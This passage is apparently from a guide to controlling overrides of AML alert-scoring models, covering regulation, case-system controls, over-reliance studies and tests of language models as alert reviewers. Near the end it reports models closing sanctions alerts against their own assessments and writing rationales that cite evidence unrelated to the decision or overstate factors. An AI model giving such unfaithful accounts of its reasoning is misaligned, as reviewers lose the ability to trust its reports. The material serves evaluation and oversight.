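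Banks also need to be careful when they use overrides to judge the model. An analyst's note that the model missed a branch closure is a reason to improve it, but if the analyst skipped the signature because all the second reviewers were on leave, the score may have been sound. The bank should record whether the analyst disagreed with the score or departed from the required treatment for another reason.

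The older guidance, in the version published by the FDIC, also warned that users are less likely to challenge a model result that benefits them. High-band alerts take analysts more work than low-band ones, so analysts will probably complain more often that scores are too high than that they are too low. If the bank adjusted its model only in response to complaints, it might gradually push dangerous alerts into lower bands. The guidance advised banks to seek criticism from people outside the business line as well. For alerts, that could mean asking independent investigators to look for low scores that should have been high.

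### The April 2026 replacement

The new guidance from the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC doesn't mention overrides. Its closest reference is to "overlays", which are adjustments to a model's output. For example, a bank might add ten points to every score for a certain type of customer because the model underestimates their risk. An overlay is a decision about the model and usually affects many alerts, so the term doesn't cover an analyst skipping a signature on one alert.

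The text also mentions that documentation can help a bank track "exceptions". A bank could reasonably count overrides as exceptions, but the passage does not refer to users departing from a model's output.

The agencies don't explain the omission. They may have just cut detail, since the new text is 12 pages long and the old one was more than 18. They still encourage feedback from users and continued monitoring of a model's performance, and it is hard to monitor an alert-ranking model properly without knowing when staff departed from what its scores required. So although the agencies no longer explicitly advise banks to analyse overrides, banks have no good reason to stop.

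The new guidance is also probably narrower than many banks' own policies. It covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates, and excludes simple rule-based software. It would cover the statistical model that scored the furniture dealer's alert, but probably not the filter that picked out the dealer's deposits. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

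The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because the agencies consider them new and rapidly evolving. The agencies say that a bank should still use its own risk management and governance to determine what controls these systems need.

Banks don't have to follow the guidance, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. But they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. For example, a bank could face action if it ignores the advice on monitoring and its model ranks suspicious alerts at the bottom of the queue.

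The April text also replaced a 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering work. The OCC's notice of the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), lists other withdrawn documents, including the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook and 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. A bank whose override policy cites any of these as current needs to update the reference. In the same notice, the OCC said the agencies planned to request information on model risk management, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

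### Credit ratings have stricter rules

Supervisors have long asked more of banks that override credit ratings. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, lets some banks use their own ratings of borrowers to calculate how much capital they need, provided they control changes to those ratings. National regulators put the standards into their own rules, and the Central Bank of Bahrain's rulebook contains a typical version.

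For ratings based on expert judgement, a bank must specify which officers may override the result, when and to what extent. For ratings from a model, it must have a process for monitoring overrides and identify the staff responsible for approving them. It must also "identify overrides and separately track their performance". These are requirements, unlike the American guidance on model risk.

One likely reason for the difference is that a better rating can reduce the capital a bank has to hold, so officers may be tempted to improve ratings without good grounds. Another is that a bank eventually finds out which borrowers default, so it can check the officers' changes. Suppose officers raise the ratings of 500 borrowers from a grade where 4% are expected to default in a year to one where 2% are. If about ten default that year, the officers were probably right, but if about 20 do, the model's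 original ratings were more accurate.

Alert review has no countable outcome like defaults, so a bank would have to track how well its overrides perform through blind re-review, which is slower and less certain.

The rest of the credit rule is easy to apply to alerts. A bank can record who may close a high-band alert without the usual signature, in what circumstances, and who must approve it. Without those details, it is hard to tell an allowed exception from a breach of policy.

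### European rules on automated decisions

From July 10, 2027, banks in the European Union will have to follow a new anti-money-laundering regulation. Its *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) allows banks to make decisions using automated processes or AI systems, but requires "meaningful human intervention" in some of those decisions.

These are decisions to start, refuse or continue a customer relationship, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, and to increase or decrease the checks on a customer. The list doesn't include ranking or closing an alert, so a bank could probably still let software order the queue without a person approving each position. But if a high score automatically put the furniture dealer under closer checks, a person would have to be meaningfully involved in that decision.

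Automatic closure of low-scored alerts, which some Dutch banks already use, is a less clear case. Monitoring a customer's transactions is itself one of the checks the regulation requires, so a lawyer might argue that closing alerts without human review reduces those checks. The more natural reading is probably that the bank has completed the check and found nothing, but a bank that relies on this reading should get legal advice before 2027.

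Two other conditions may matter even where the rule on human intervention doesn't apply. The system can use only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer checks. Customers can also ask for an explanation of a decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicion. Article 76 doesn't require an override log, but a bank will find it hard to explain a decision if it hasn't recorded what the system recommended, who made the final choice and why.

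The article doesn't define "meaningful" either. Suppose a system recommends ending 200 customer relationships in a year, and staff approve all 200 after looking at each for less than a minute. Formally, a person made every decision, but a supervisor would have good reason to doubt that staff had really considered them. Records of cases in which staff rejected a recommendation, with their reasons, would be better evidence that they were free to disagree, though they wouldn't prove that the staff were right.

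The EU's AI Act has its own human oversight duties, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. Money laundering isn't the same as fraud, so the exception doesn't fully settle whether a model that ranks money-laundering alerts is high-risk. But the high-risk list doesn't mention ranking a bank's own money-laundering alerts, and its law enforcement entries cover systems used by the authorities or on their behalf. A model that only ranks alerts is therefore probably outside the oversight duties, though this could change if the bank also used its scores to decide who gets a loan.

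## Controls that reduce silent overrides

Analysts are most likely to override silently when skipping a required step is easier than doing it or explaining why they skipped it. A bank can make steps harder to skip, make explanations quicker, or check more of the work afterwards. It would probably start with changes to the case system, because these cost little once they are running, and then add controls that take staff time every month.

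### Assigning alerts

A "next alert" button gives each analyst the highest-ranked unopened alert that they are trained to handle. Analysts never see a list, so they can't take the easy alerts first. Nobody owns an alert until they open it, so unopened alerts don't wait for someone who is on leave. The button prevents most out-of-order work and much of the ageing of alerts. Giving each analyst 20 alerts on Monday morning works less well because they can still choose which to open first.

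The button costs little to run, but analysts lose some useful freedom. The software should release linked alerts together to restore some of that freedom.

An analyst can get around the button by opening a difficult alert, putting it on hold and asking for the next one. A limit of five held alerts per analyst would still allow for real waits, such as a call back from a branch. If holds and reassignments rise while out-of-order work falls, analysts are probably avoiding the same alerts by holding or reassigning them.

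### Blocking closure until the steps are done

The bank can also disable the close button on a high-band alert until the log contains a second signature or a recorded exception. This turns most silent closures into recorded ones.

Hospitals have used similar blocks for years. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied warnings about dangerous drug combinations in 36 American primary care practices. If a combination was life-threatening, the doctor had to stop one of the drugs before continuing. If it was likely to cause serious injury, the doctor could override the warning by choosing a reason. For less serious combinations, the warning appeared without interrupting the doctor.

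The middle option suits a missing signature best. If the bank allowed no exceptions and every second reviewer was away, an analyst might escalate an innocent customer's alert just to clear it. The block must also cover band changes, which would otherwise remove the need for a signature.

Suppose analysts now get a signature for 20 of the 60 closures a month that used to be silent, and record an exception for the other 40. Recorded overrides would rise from 50 to 90. A manager who looked only at the register would think the problem had nearly doubled, although total overrides had fallen from 110 to 90.

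A block checks only that a step appears in the log, so analysts may open the required records without reading them. Very short viewing times are one sign of this. If investigators start to return more unnecessary escalations from the high band, analysts may be escalating to avoid the extra steps.

### Override reasons that someone can check

Asking for a reason is easy, but people often give useless ones. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overridden alerts at two Saudi Arabian hospitals, where staff could pick from 11 reasons. They picked none for 38% of the overrides and "physician approved override" for another 43%. They typed a comment for fewer than 0.5%, and about two-thirds of those comments were meaningless characters, such as "CCCC".

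American doctors did somewhat better. Slight and colleagues reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 doctors and other prescribers who overrode warnings most often. The prescribers gave "other" as their reason 98 times and left the explanation blank in 80 of those. But the patients' notes contained a possible reason for 70 of the 80, so a blank field doesn't mean the person had no reason.

A specific reason can also be untrue. In 121 of the overrides that the researchers considered appropriate, the prescriber chose "will monitor as recommended", but prescribers did the monitoring in only 43 of them (36%). A bank should therefore prefer reasons that state facts someone can check over promises such as "will keep an eye on this customer".

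FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* recommends recording a reason code for every credit override and avoiding vague codes such as "general" or "miscellaneous". FICO sells scoring software, but the Saudi figures support its advice. San Luis Obispo County's *Probation Department Policy/Procedure Manual* gives officers specific grounds for overriding an offender's risk level, such as a victim who still lives with the offender and continues to receive threats.

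The hypothetical bank could use the following list.

| Reason | What the analyst adds | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Another case already covers the activity | Case number | Open the case |
| No second reviewer was available | Who the analyst asked | Staff calendar |
| System fault | Fault ticket number | IT records |
| The score used wrong or old data | The correct value | Customer record |
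| The model lacks a relevant fact | The fact and where to find it | The file |
| Other | One sentence | A manager reads every entry |

Compliance software can already support such a list. KYC360's *Risk Override*, documentation for a customer-screening product, describes a configurable menu of reasons and a record of the user and time.

Comments are still useful because they can show which reasons the menu lacks. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a blood pressure alert for kidney patients, which doctors overrode in 60% of cases. In 98 comments, some doctors disagreed with the recommendation and others were leaving the matter to a colleague, but the menu included neither reason.

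Recording 110 overrides a month at one minute each would take less than two hours. If one reason accounts for most of them, or the use of "other" keeps growing, analysts may be choosing from the list without thinking. Software can reject a comment like "CCCC", but analysts will soon learn to type longer meaningless ones. Having a manager read the comments and reply to some is probably more effective.

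### A second reviewer for high-band closures

Second review is the most expensive regular control so far. At ten minutes each, the bank's 700 high-band closures take

700 × 10 / 60 ≈ 117 hours a month,

or about three hours per analyst. Ten minutes is enough only if the second reviewer reads the first analyst's file and checks the main records. A full review takes 20 minutes in this example, an assumption that *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) also makes and labels hypothetical. At that length, second reviews would take 233 hours, so a bank should time some of its own before setting a budget.

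In the earlier re-review example, second reviewers correctly refused 50 proposed closures a month. Including those refusals, they would review 750 files a month in 125 hours, or two and a half hours for each wrong closure they stopped.

Requiring a second signature to close an alert gives analysts one more step to skip, so it reduces silent overrides only if the signature is easy to get. The software can send each proposed closure to a randomly chosen reviewer who is free, which also prevents two friends from always signing for each other. The reviewer can then check whether the first analyst opened the required evidence.

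Second review fails when reviewers sign without reading. At a rate of 50 refusals in 750 files, a reviewer who handles 19 files a month has about a 27% chance of refusing none, so one month without a refusal is weak evidence that the reviewer isn't reading. Over six months, the chance falls below 0.1%, so a reviewer with no refusals in that time is probably not reading the files.

Second reviewers can also introduce their own biases. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* reports a concern that lenders lose the objectivity of a credit score when they add subjective second reviews. A second reviewer of alerts should therefore apply the same written escalation conditions as the first analyst.

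### Choosing files for quality assurance

A random sample is a poor way to find silent overrides. If QA checks 5% of all 9,460 closures, it will read 473 files, which takes 158 hours at 20 minutes a file. On average, it will find only three of the 60 silent overrides, and there is a 5% chance that it will find none. QA can instead use the log to identify all 60 and read them in 20 hours.

But reading only those 60 could miss most of the wrong closures. The bank could check every override and random samples of the other closures, with results like these.

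| Closures | Total | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent overrides | 60 | 60 | 9 | 9 |
| Recorded overrides | 50 | 50 | 3 | 3 |
| Other high-band | 590 | 100 | 3 | 18 |
| Medium-band | 2,820 | 100 | 2 | 56 |
| Low-band | 5,940 | 100 | 1 | 59 |
| All | 9,460 | 410 | 18 | 145 |

These checks take 137 hours, less than the 5% sample. The checkers found mistakes in 18 of 410 files, or 4.4%, but the estimate for the whole bank is lower, at 145 of 9,460, or 1.5%, because the sample contains so many overrides. The low-band estimate depends on a single file, so the true number in that band could be from a few to more than 300. Several months of checks would narrow that range.

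QA should also read the overdue and downgraded alerts that the log identifies.

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models that clear possible matches with sanctions lists. The paper advises drawing the human review sample from the matches the model dismisses, not the ones it escalates, because the risk is in the dismissals.

Mondaq's *Quality Control Unveiled*, an article by a consultancy that sells quality-control software, suggests larger samples for junior analysts and smaller ones for the most senior. This suits training but could miss many overrides. The radiologists described earlier departed from their queues more often as they gained experience. Slight and colleagues also found that staff physicians, the more experienced group, were less likely than other prescribers to do what they had promised when overriding a warning.

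A better approach is to sample more files from people who override often, without identifying those people to the checkers. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* took 200 of its 300 warnings from frequent overriders and 100 from other prescribers. The reviewers knew some files might come from frequent overriders, but they didn't know anyone's override rate.

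QA fails if checkers only confirm that every box contains an answer, without assessing the decisions. This is happening if they pass 99% of files while blind re-review keeps finding mistakes in the same files.

### Test alerts with known answers

A test alert is a copy of an old alert, with the names changed, that the bank puts into the ordinary queue after senior investigators have agreed what the outcome should be. Test alerts don't directly stop any form of override, but they can expose analysts and second reviewers who complete every step without thinking about the case.

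Test alerts can also show how much the AI score influences decisions. Suppose the bank uses 40 test alerts a month that analysts should escalate, and randomly labels half of them high and half medium. Both bands require the same evidence checks, so the label should not affect the first analyst's decision. If analysts escalate 18 of the 20 labelled high but only 11 of the 20 labelled medium, they are probably relying on the label. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 30.

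The 40 tests take 13 hours at 20 minutes each, plus preparation time. The bank should tell analysts that tests exist, and it must remove each one before an investigator can file a report about an invented customer.

Analysts may learn to recognise test alerts from details such as an account with no history before last month. If they spend much longer on the tests than on ordinary alerts, they have probably recognised them.

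### Discussing disputed alerts

Some analysts skip a step because they think it is pointless, and sampling their work will not change their minds. A monthly one-hour session in groups of ten would take 40 hours in total and give them a chance to argue against the step. Each analyst should write down a decision before the discussion starts, so that the most senior person doesn't settle it by speaking first.

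These sessions can reveal that the policy lacks an option. In the mule-detection trial reported in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, the three analysts said in structured feedback on their alerts that staff could watch some higher-risk accounts with small transactions for a few weeks, because bad activity often followed within that time. If a bank allows only closing or escalating, an analyst who wants to wait may simply leave the alert open past its deadline. The bank could stop those silent overrides by adding a short monitoring period as an option.

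A session can also teach everyone the same wrong answer. If analysts agree more about the alerts they have discussed but no more about new ones, they are memorising cases.

### The monthly report to the model's owner

Whoever is responsible for the scoring model needs to know where staff depart from the treatment required for each score. A monthly report, which might take eight hours to prepare, should break overrides down by band, alert type and reason, and show the re-review results alongside. The report doesn't stop any of the four forms of override by itself, but it can remove a cause they share.

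Reports are useful partly because overrides tend to cluster. Eight drugs accounted for about three-quarters of the overrides that Slight and colleagues examined. If 30 of the bank's 110 overrides concern shops with well-documented sales, adding card takings to the model may reduce overrides more than retraining the analysts would.

Some clusters come from the way people work. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that physicians were right to ignore. It appeared whenever they started checking a patient's medicines before pharmacists had finished their part.

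The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, distinguishes overrides that reject a risk the system would accept from those that accept a risk the system would reject. The report needs a similar distinction, so it should also list the 60 low-band alerts that analysts escalate each month. The owner can then see which scores may be too low.

The owner should test any revision before using it. In 2011 guidance that has since been withdrawn, the OCC recommended comparing the original and adjusted models against the same outcomes. For alerts, those outcomes should come from blind re-review, not from the analysts' own dispositions.

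The report has failed if the same pattern appears month after month and nobody has either changed the model or explained why not.

### How friction can make decisions worse

Most of these controls make it more tedious for analysts to depart from the required treatment. The main objection is that analysts will learn to accept the score, or to pick whatever reason gets them past the screen. There would then be fewer silent overrides but more wrong decisions.

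This could easily happen in the low band. The bank's analysts normally escalate 60 low-band alerts a month. Suppose the new controls make them nervous about disagreeing with the model, and they escalate only 30. Closing a low-band alert isn't an override, so the override figures would look no worse. The other 30 alerts would be among almost 6,000 closures, and a QA sample of 100 closures would include, on average, 0.5 of them.

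Experiments show that people can rely heavily on wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers invented the suggestions and deliberately included many errors, so these figures don't describe any real system, but they do show that experience gives only partial protection.

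A reviewer can make the same mistake as a model without relying on its advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 57% of cases, compared with 40% for doctors who hadn't seen it. The difference could be due to chance, and the 40% shows that people often make the same mistake as a model on their own. A bank therefore can't attribute every wrong closure of a low-scored alert to the score. Randomly changing the label on test alerts separates the label's influence from mistakes reviewers would have made anyway.

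Asking analysts whether they trust the score isn't enough either. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly nurses, trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied on AI advice much less.

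The closest evidence comes from fraud analysts, but it is weak. The three analysts in *How can I choose an explainer?* reviewed 200 payments without the model's score and another 200 with it. With the score, they took 45 seconds instead of 60, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 51% and their agreement (kappa) from 0.41 to −0.02.

The study's design makes it risky to conclude that scores make analysts worse. The researchers chose payments that the model was unsure about and made half of them fraudulent. The analysts always worked without the score first, and the agreement figures come from only about 25 payments in each stage. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* repeated the experiment with the same analysts, the real fraud rate of 15% and an option to escalate. It also measured mistakes by what they would cost the merchant.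 It reached very different conclusions about the value of scores and explanations, and found no evidence that the explanations it tested improved on the score alone.

### Deciding before seeing the score

One way to limit over-reliance is to have analysts make a provisional decision before they see the score. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tested this order with people reading X-ray images. After they saw the AI feedback, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). So a first judgement doesn't stop people from changing a right answer to a wrong one. The reported figures don't compare this order with showing the AI's answer first.

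Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which making people commit to a judgement first, or withholding information from them, reduced over-reliance more reliably than explanations did. But three such methods failed in a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. They worked especially poorly for people who don't much enjoy hard thinking.

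The same paper reports that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. An explanation of the dealer's score might therefore help if it links directly to the three deposits and their branches, because the analyst can check it in seconds, but it probably won't help if it only lists abstract factors.

Extra steps also annoy people. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which the methods that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. Too much disruption can also worsen performance.

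Most override controls slow analysts down when they depart from what a score requires. A bank that uses only these controls pushes its analysts towards the score. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests adding an extra click or a disclaimer at important points, which slows people down before they accept AI output, so that they rely on it less.

The hypothetical bank could hide the score and band on a random tenth of alerts until the analyst has recorded a provisional decision. If this takes an extra minute on each of 1,000 alerts a month, it will add about 17 hours of work. These alerts would have to arrive at random points in the day, or analysts could guess the band from the order of the queue. The bank would then have a record of each decision that changed after the score appeared, and blind re-review could show whether the changes were improvements.

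Letting analysts adjust a model's output might also reduce resentment and correct real errors, but there is little evidence for this. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people were better at checking and steering an AI's data analysis when they could edit its intermediate goals and assumptions, but changing a risk score is a different task. A cautious version would let an analyst correct a wrong input, such as an outdated turnover figure, and have the software recalculate the score. If the new score puts the alert in a lower band, the original treatment should still apply until a second person approves the correction, so that corrections don't become another way to avoid the second signature.

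### Making disagreement cheap

The best answer to the objection about friction is to make recording a disagreement quick and safe. At the hypothetical bank, an analyst could choose a reason, add one fact and finish within a minute. Overrides would not count against anyone's performance rating, although entering a false reason would still be misconduct.

There should be no target for the number of overrides either. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies of medication alerts, found override rates from 46% to 96%. The share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%, so a high override rate alone doesn't show whether the staff or the alerts are at fault.

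The bank has to look at override rates, errors and reasons together. It should measure errors by re-reviewing alerts in every band and by using test alerts, because escalations that analysts failed to make won't appear among the overrides.

| Silent overrides | Recorded overrides | Errors | Reasons | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Rise | Fall | Varied, and true when checked | The controls are working |
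| Fall | Fall | Rise | Few | Analysts are following the score |
| Fall | Rise | Unchanged | One reason dominates | Analysts are picking any reason |
| Fall | Rise | Low throughout | Varied, and true when checked | The policy or the model needs changing |

A Government of Canada study found a similar result in a prison service. It looked at cases in which staff overrode the standard assessment and placed women offenders in a more or less intensive programme than it indicated. The recorded reasons were consistent with policy, but there were more overrides than expected, which a review of the reasons alone would have missed.

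A bank can make these patterns easier to interpret by first introducing the controls for 20 randomly chosen analysts and comparing their work with that of the other 20 for a few months. If errors rise only in the first group, the controls are the likely cause.

### What a small firm and a large bank need

A small firm doesn't need every control. Suppose it has three analysts and 300 alerts a month, with the same override rate and mix of bands as the hypothetical bank. It would have about 21 high-band closures and three overrides a month.

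| Control | Minimum for the small firm | Fuller set for the large bank |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | Assign high-band alerts every morning | "Next alert" button |
| Required steps | Compare closures with signatures once a month (1 hour) | Block closures and band changes |
| Override reasons | Six reasons in a shared register | Six reasons in the case system (2 hours) |
| Second review | 21 closures (3.5 hours) | 700 closures (117 hours) |
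| QA | Every override and 20 random closures (8 hours) | Weighted sample of 410 (137 hours) |
| Test alerts | None | 40 (13 hours) |
| Score hidden at first | None | 1,000 alerts (17 hours) |
| Disputed alerts | One hour together (3 hours) | One hour in groups (40 hours) |
| Report to the model's owner | One page (1 hour) | Full report (8 hours) |
| Total each month | About 16 hours | About 334 hours |

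Assuming 21 working days of six productive hours each, this takes about 4% of the small firm's analyst time and 7% of the large bank's. The totals exclude the work of changing the software and preparing the test alerts.

A small firm often buys its scoring model, so the report should go to whoever manages the contract as well as the supplier. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* treats continued monitoring of a supplier's model as sound practice, although the guidance is aimed mainly at larger banks.

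Blind re-review is harder with three analysts, because each will recognise the others' files. The firm could pay an outside investigator to do the QA checks one day a month. It can leave out the test alerts, because three people who sit together would soon spot an invented customer.

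## Giving the first review to a language model

If 40 analysts have 40 different thresholds, one remedy is to have a single reviewer read every alert. No person could read all 10,000 of the hypothetical bank's monthly alerts, but a large language model could. A large language model is software trained on text that can read a file and write a reasoned answer. Using one would remove one source of inconsistency, because an alert's outcome would no longer depend on which analyst received it. The model might still treat similar alerts differently, or make the same mistake on all of them.

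### How the system reviews an alert

Torres and colleagues propose a system that follows the usual steps. For the furniture dealer's alert, software first gathers the rule that raised it, the deposits, the customer's profile, the relevant policy passages and similar past cases, and gives each item an identifier. The language model then identifies which evidence supports suspicion, which contradicts it and what is missing. It recommends a disposition and writes a rationale that cites the identifiers. A separate program checks that the cited items exist and that amounts and dates match, and returns the draft for correction if either check fails.

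A bank can limit the model to writing summaries, let it recommend a disposition that takes effect only if an analyst accepts it, or let it close alerts itself. Good performance in one of these uses is weak evidence that the model will perform well in the others.

### Repeatable, consistent and right

"Consistent" can mean several things when the reviewer is a model, and a bank needs a separate test for each.

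| Property | Test on the dealer's alert |
|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated runs | Submit the identical file ten times |
| Same answer on similar alerts | Change something irrelevant, such as the shop's name or the order of the deposits |
| Right answer | Compare the result with a blind decision by senior investigators using the written criteria |

A language model can produce different text from the same input because it normally chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature can reduce this randomness to zero, but the output may still vary. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test in which a large model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs on the same input, because the number of requests the computer processed together varied.

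A language model that reviews the same alert more than once sometimes changes its decision, which matters more than a change in wording. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compared repeated runs on up to 50 invented compliance alerts. The share of alerts that received the same decision in every run ranged from 68% to 100%, depending on the model. One of the models that scored 100% never looked anything up in 400 runs. Some of the agreement may be artificial, because the software recorded "investigate" whenever it couldn't find a valid decision in the model's reply.

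Newer models still sometimes give different decisions when they review the same case more than once. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 50 compliance alerts and 50 data-quality problems. On average, about 95% and 94% of runs gave the most common decision for their case. A case still scores 67% when one of its three runs differs, so these averages mean that roughly one case in six got more than one answer. The cases were written to cover different outcomes, so decisions would probably change less often in a bank's ordinary workload, which includes many alerts that are easy to close.

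The steps behind the decisions varied much more. The full sequence of lookups, including the requests and results, matched the most common sequence in only about half of the runs. In one data-quality case, Claude Sonnet 5 escalated all three times, so comparing only the decisions would not have shown that a differently worded search in one run missed a record of 50 earlier cases that the other two runs found.

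There is less evidence on similar alerts. Torres and colleagues define a test that makes irrelevant changes to an alert and counts how often the decision stays the same, but they report no result for it. A bank could run this test itself, because a model can review the same alert repeatedly without retaining its earlier reviews. If the decision changes, the bank can send the alert to an analyst.

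### The November 2026 sanctions test

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* tests whether models give the right answer. The researcher, who works at a Turkish bank, registered the hypotheses and statistical tests before running any model on the study data. The models were open-weight, so a bank can run them on its own computers.

The test used 12,200 invented customers and 7,103 entries for people on the British and EU sanctions lists. 1,200 of the customers represented listed people, some with Turkish spellings or typing errors in their names. Half of these 1,200 had a small discrepancy in their date of birth, such as a swapped day and month. The other 11,000 customers included namesakes with different birth dates and people with a similar surname and the same birth date.

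A written policy allowed a reviewer to close an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was someone else. Small date discrepancies and spelling variants didn't count. Three models and three simple rules reviewed each alert under this policy. One rule escalated everything. Another escalated only exact date matches and missed 49% of the listed people. The third is the most useful comparison. It closed an alert if the birth dates conflicted under the policy and otherwise relied on a name-similarity score.

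These are the results for alerts raised by ordinary name matching.

| Reviewer | Listed people missed, as registered | Missed after removing faulty test customers | Innocent customers escalated per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 0% | 0 | 135.5 |
| Policy rule | 1.8% | 0 | 24.4 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 1.9% | 21 of 1,097 | 16.9 |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 2.2% | 24 of 1,097 | 7.0 |
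| gemma-4-31b | 1.5% | 17 of 1,097 | 0.6 |

All three models made far fewer unnecessary escalations than the policy rule. Gemma escalated seven innocent customers, while the rule escalated 298. Most of the reduction came from names, because the rule couldn't distinguish a different surname from another spelling of the same one.

The safety result is less encouraging. To pass the registered test, a model's miss rate had to be less than 2 percentage points above the rule's, and all three models passed. But the rule should have missed nobody. The researcher traced its misses to a mistake in the test data, which gave 21 listed customers birth dates that conflicted with the list. The rule closed their alerts, as the policy required, and was marked wrong for it. The models were marked right for escalating nearly all of them, even though this violated the policy.

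Without those customers, the rule missed nobody and no model passed. The upper limits for the models' extra misses ranged from 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points. The researcher ran this second analysis after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than a registered one, but the original pass is hard to defend once the mistake is known.

Name matching failed to raise an alert for about 83 of the 1,200 listed people, more than three times as many as any model missed. A better first reviewer can't catch those people because there is no alert to review. The study had no human analysts, so it doesn't show whether the models would do better or worse than a bank's staff.

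### Checking decisions against the model's own assessments

Before giving its decision, each model had to state whether the names and birth dates matched. The decisions followed these assessments in 98.6% to 100% of alerts, but 17 of Qwen's 24 misses were alerts it closed even though its own assessment called for escalation.

The paper proposes having software compare the model's assessments with its decision. At the hypothetical bank, if a model wrote that the sale explained the amount but nothing explained the pattern, the software would block it from closing the dealer's alert. This check requires almost no resources and would have caught those 17 misses, but none of the 38 by the other two models, whose decisions followed from wrong assessments. DeepSeek mostly treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, and Gemma mostly treated variants of a name as different names.

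The paper therefore recommends using a fixed rule to compare the dates and escalating whenever there is any doubt about a name. It did not test this combination.

Human reviewers can fail to find missed people even if they sample only the alerts that a model closes, as the paper advises. Gemma closed the alerts of roughly 1,660 customers, including the 17 it missed, so a random sample of 100 would have about a one in three chance of containing none of the 17. A real bank has far fewer sanctioned customers than this test did, so its sample would usually contain no missed people. The bank would do better to sample more of the closures that rest on a name judgement alone, which caused 11 of Gemma's 17 misses, and to add test alerts for people known to be on a list.

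### What citations and counterfactual checks add

A rationale can cite real evidence that had no effect on the decision. To detect this, Torres and colleagues use counterfactual checks, in which software changes one fact and the model reviews the alert again. Suppose the model's rationale for escalating the dealer's alert cites a deposit at the branch across town. If the software moves that deposit to the usual branch and the model still escalates with the same rationale, the rationale was not a true account of the decision.

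Their April 2026 paper tested the approach mainly on artificial money-laundering data.

| System | Escalations that were right | Suspicious alerts escalated | Citations to real items | Proper response when key evidence was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 62% | 39% |
| With evidence retrieval | 49% | 73% | 96% | 57% |
| With retrieval and counterfactual checks | 53% | 75% | 98% | 76% |
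| Model of transaction networks, no language model | 46% | 71% | – | – |

Retrieval made the larger difference, and the language model alone did worse than the older kind of model. Even the full system failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts. The paper doesn't name the language models. It also doesn't give margins of error, so the small gap between the last two language-model systems may be due to chance.

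A citation to a real item can still be irrelevant. In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the legal clauses in test cases with clauses that didn't apply. A small Llama model still flagged 90% of the cases that broke the rules, compared with 100% when it had the right clauses. It often quoted a wrong clause word for word, and the system's citation check accepted every such quotation because the text was genuine. A bank's checkers therefore have to read the cited passage and judge whether it supports the conclusion.

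### One month with three analysts

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (July 2026) describes a money-mule system from OCBC, a bank in Singapore. Its main result is that the share of alerts confirmed as mules rose from 61% to 89% in a one-month trial. This isn't evidence that language models make good first reviewers, because a conventional statistical model ranked the customers and analysts decided the alerts. The language model only turned the ranking model's main reasons into a short narrative.

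So large a rise is unlikely to be due to chance. But the ranking model and the narratives were introduced together, and no group of analysts worked without the narratives, so the trial can't separate their effects. The same analysts read the narratives and confirmed the mules, so a persuasive narrative could have raised the confirmation rate. A one-month trial at one bank also can't show whether the improvement would last once criminals adapted, or whether analysts had become more consistent.

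The bank checked the narratives separately on 20 confirmed cases. The chosen model scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. A common fault among the three models the bank compared was exaggerating how much a factor had contributed to the score, occasionally tenfold.

### Claims from newer deployments

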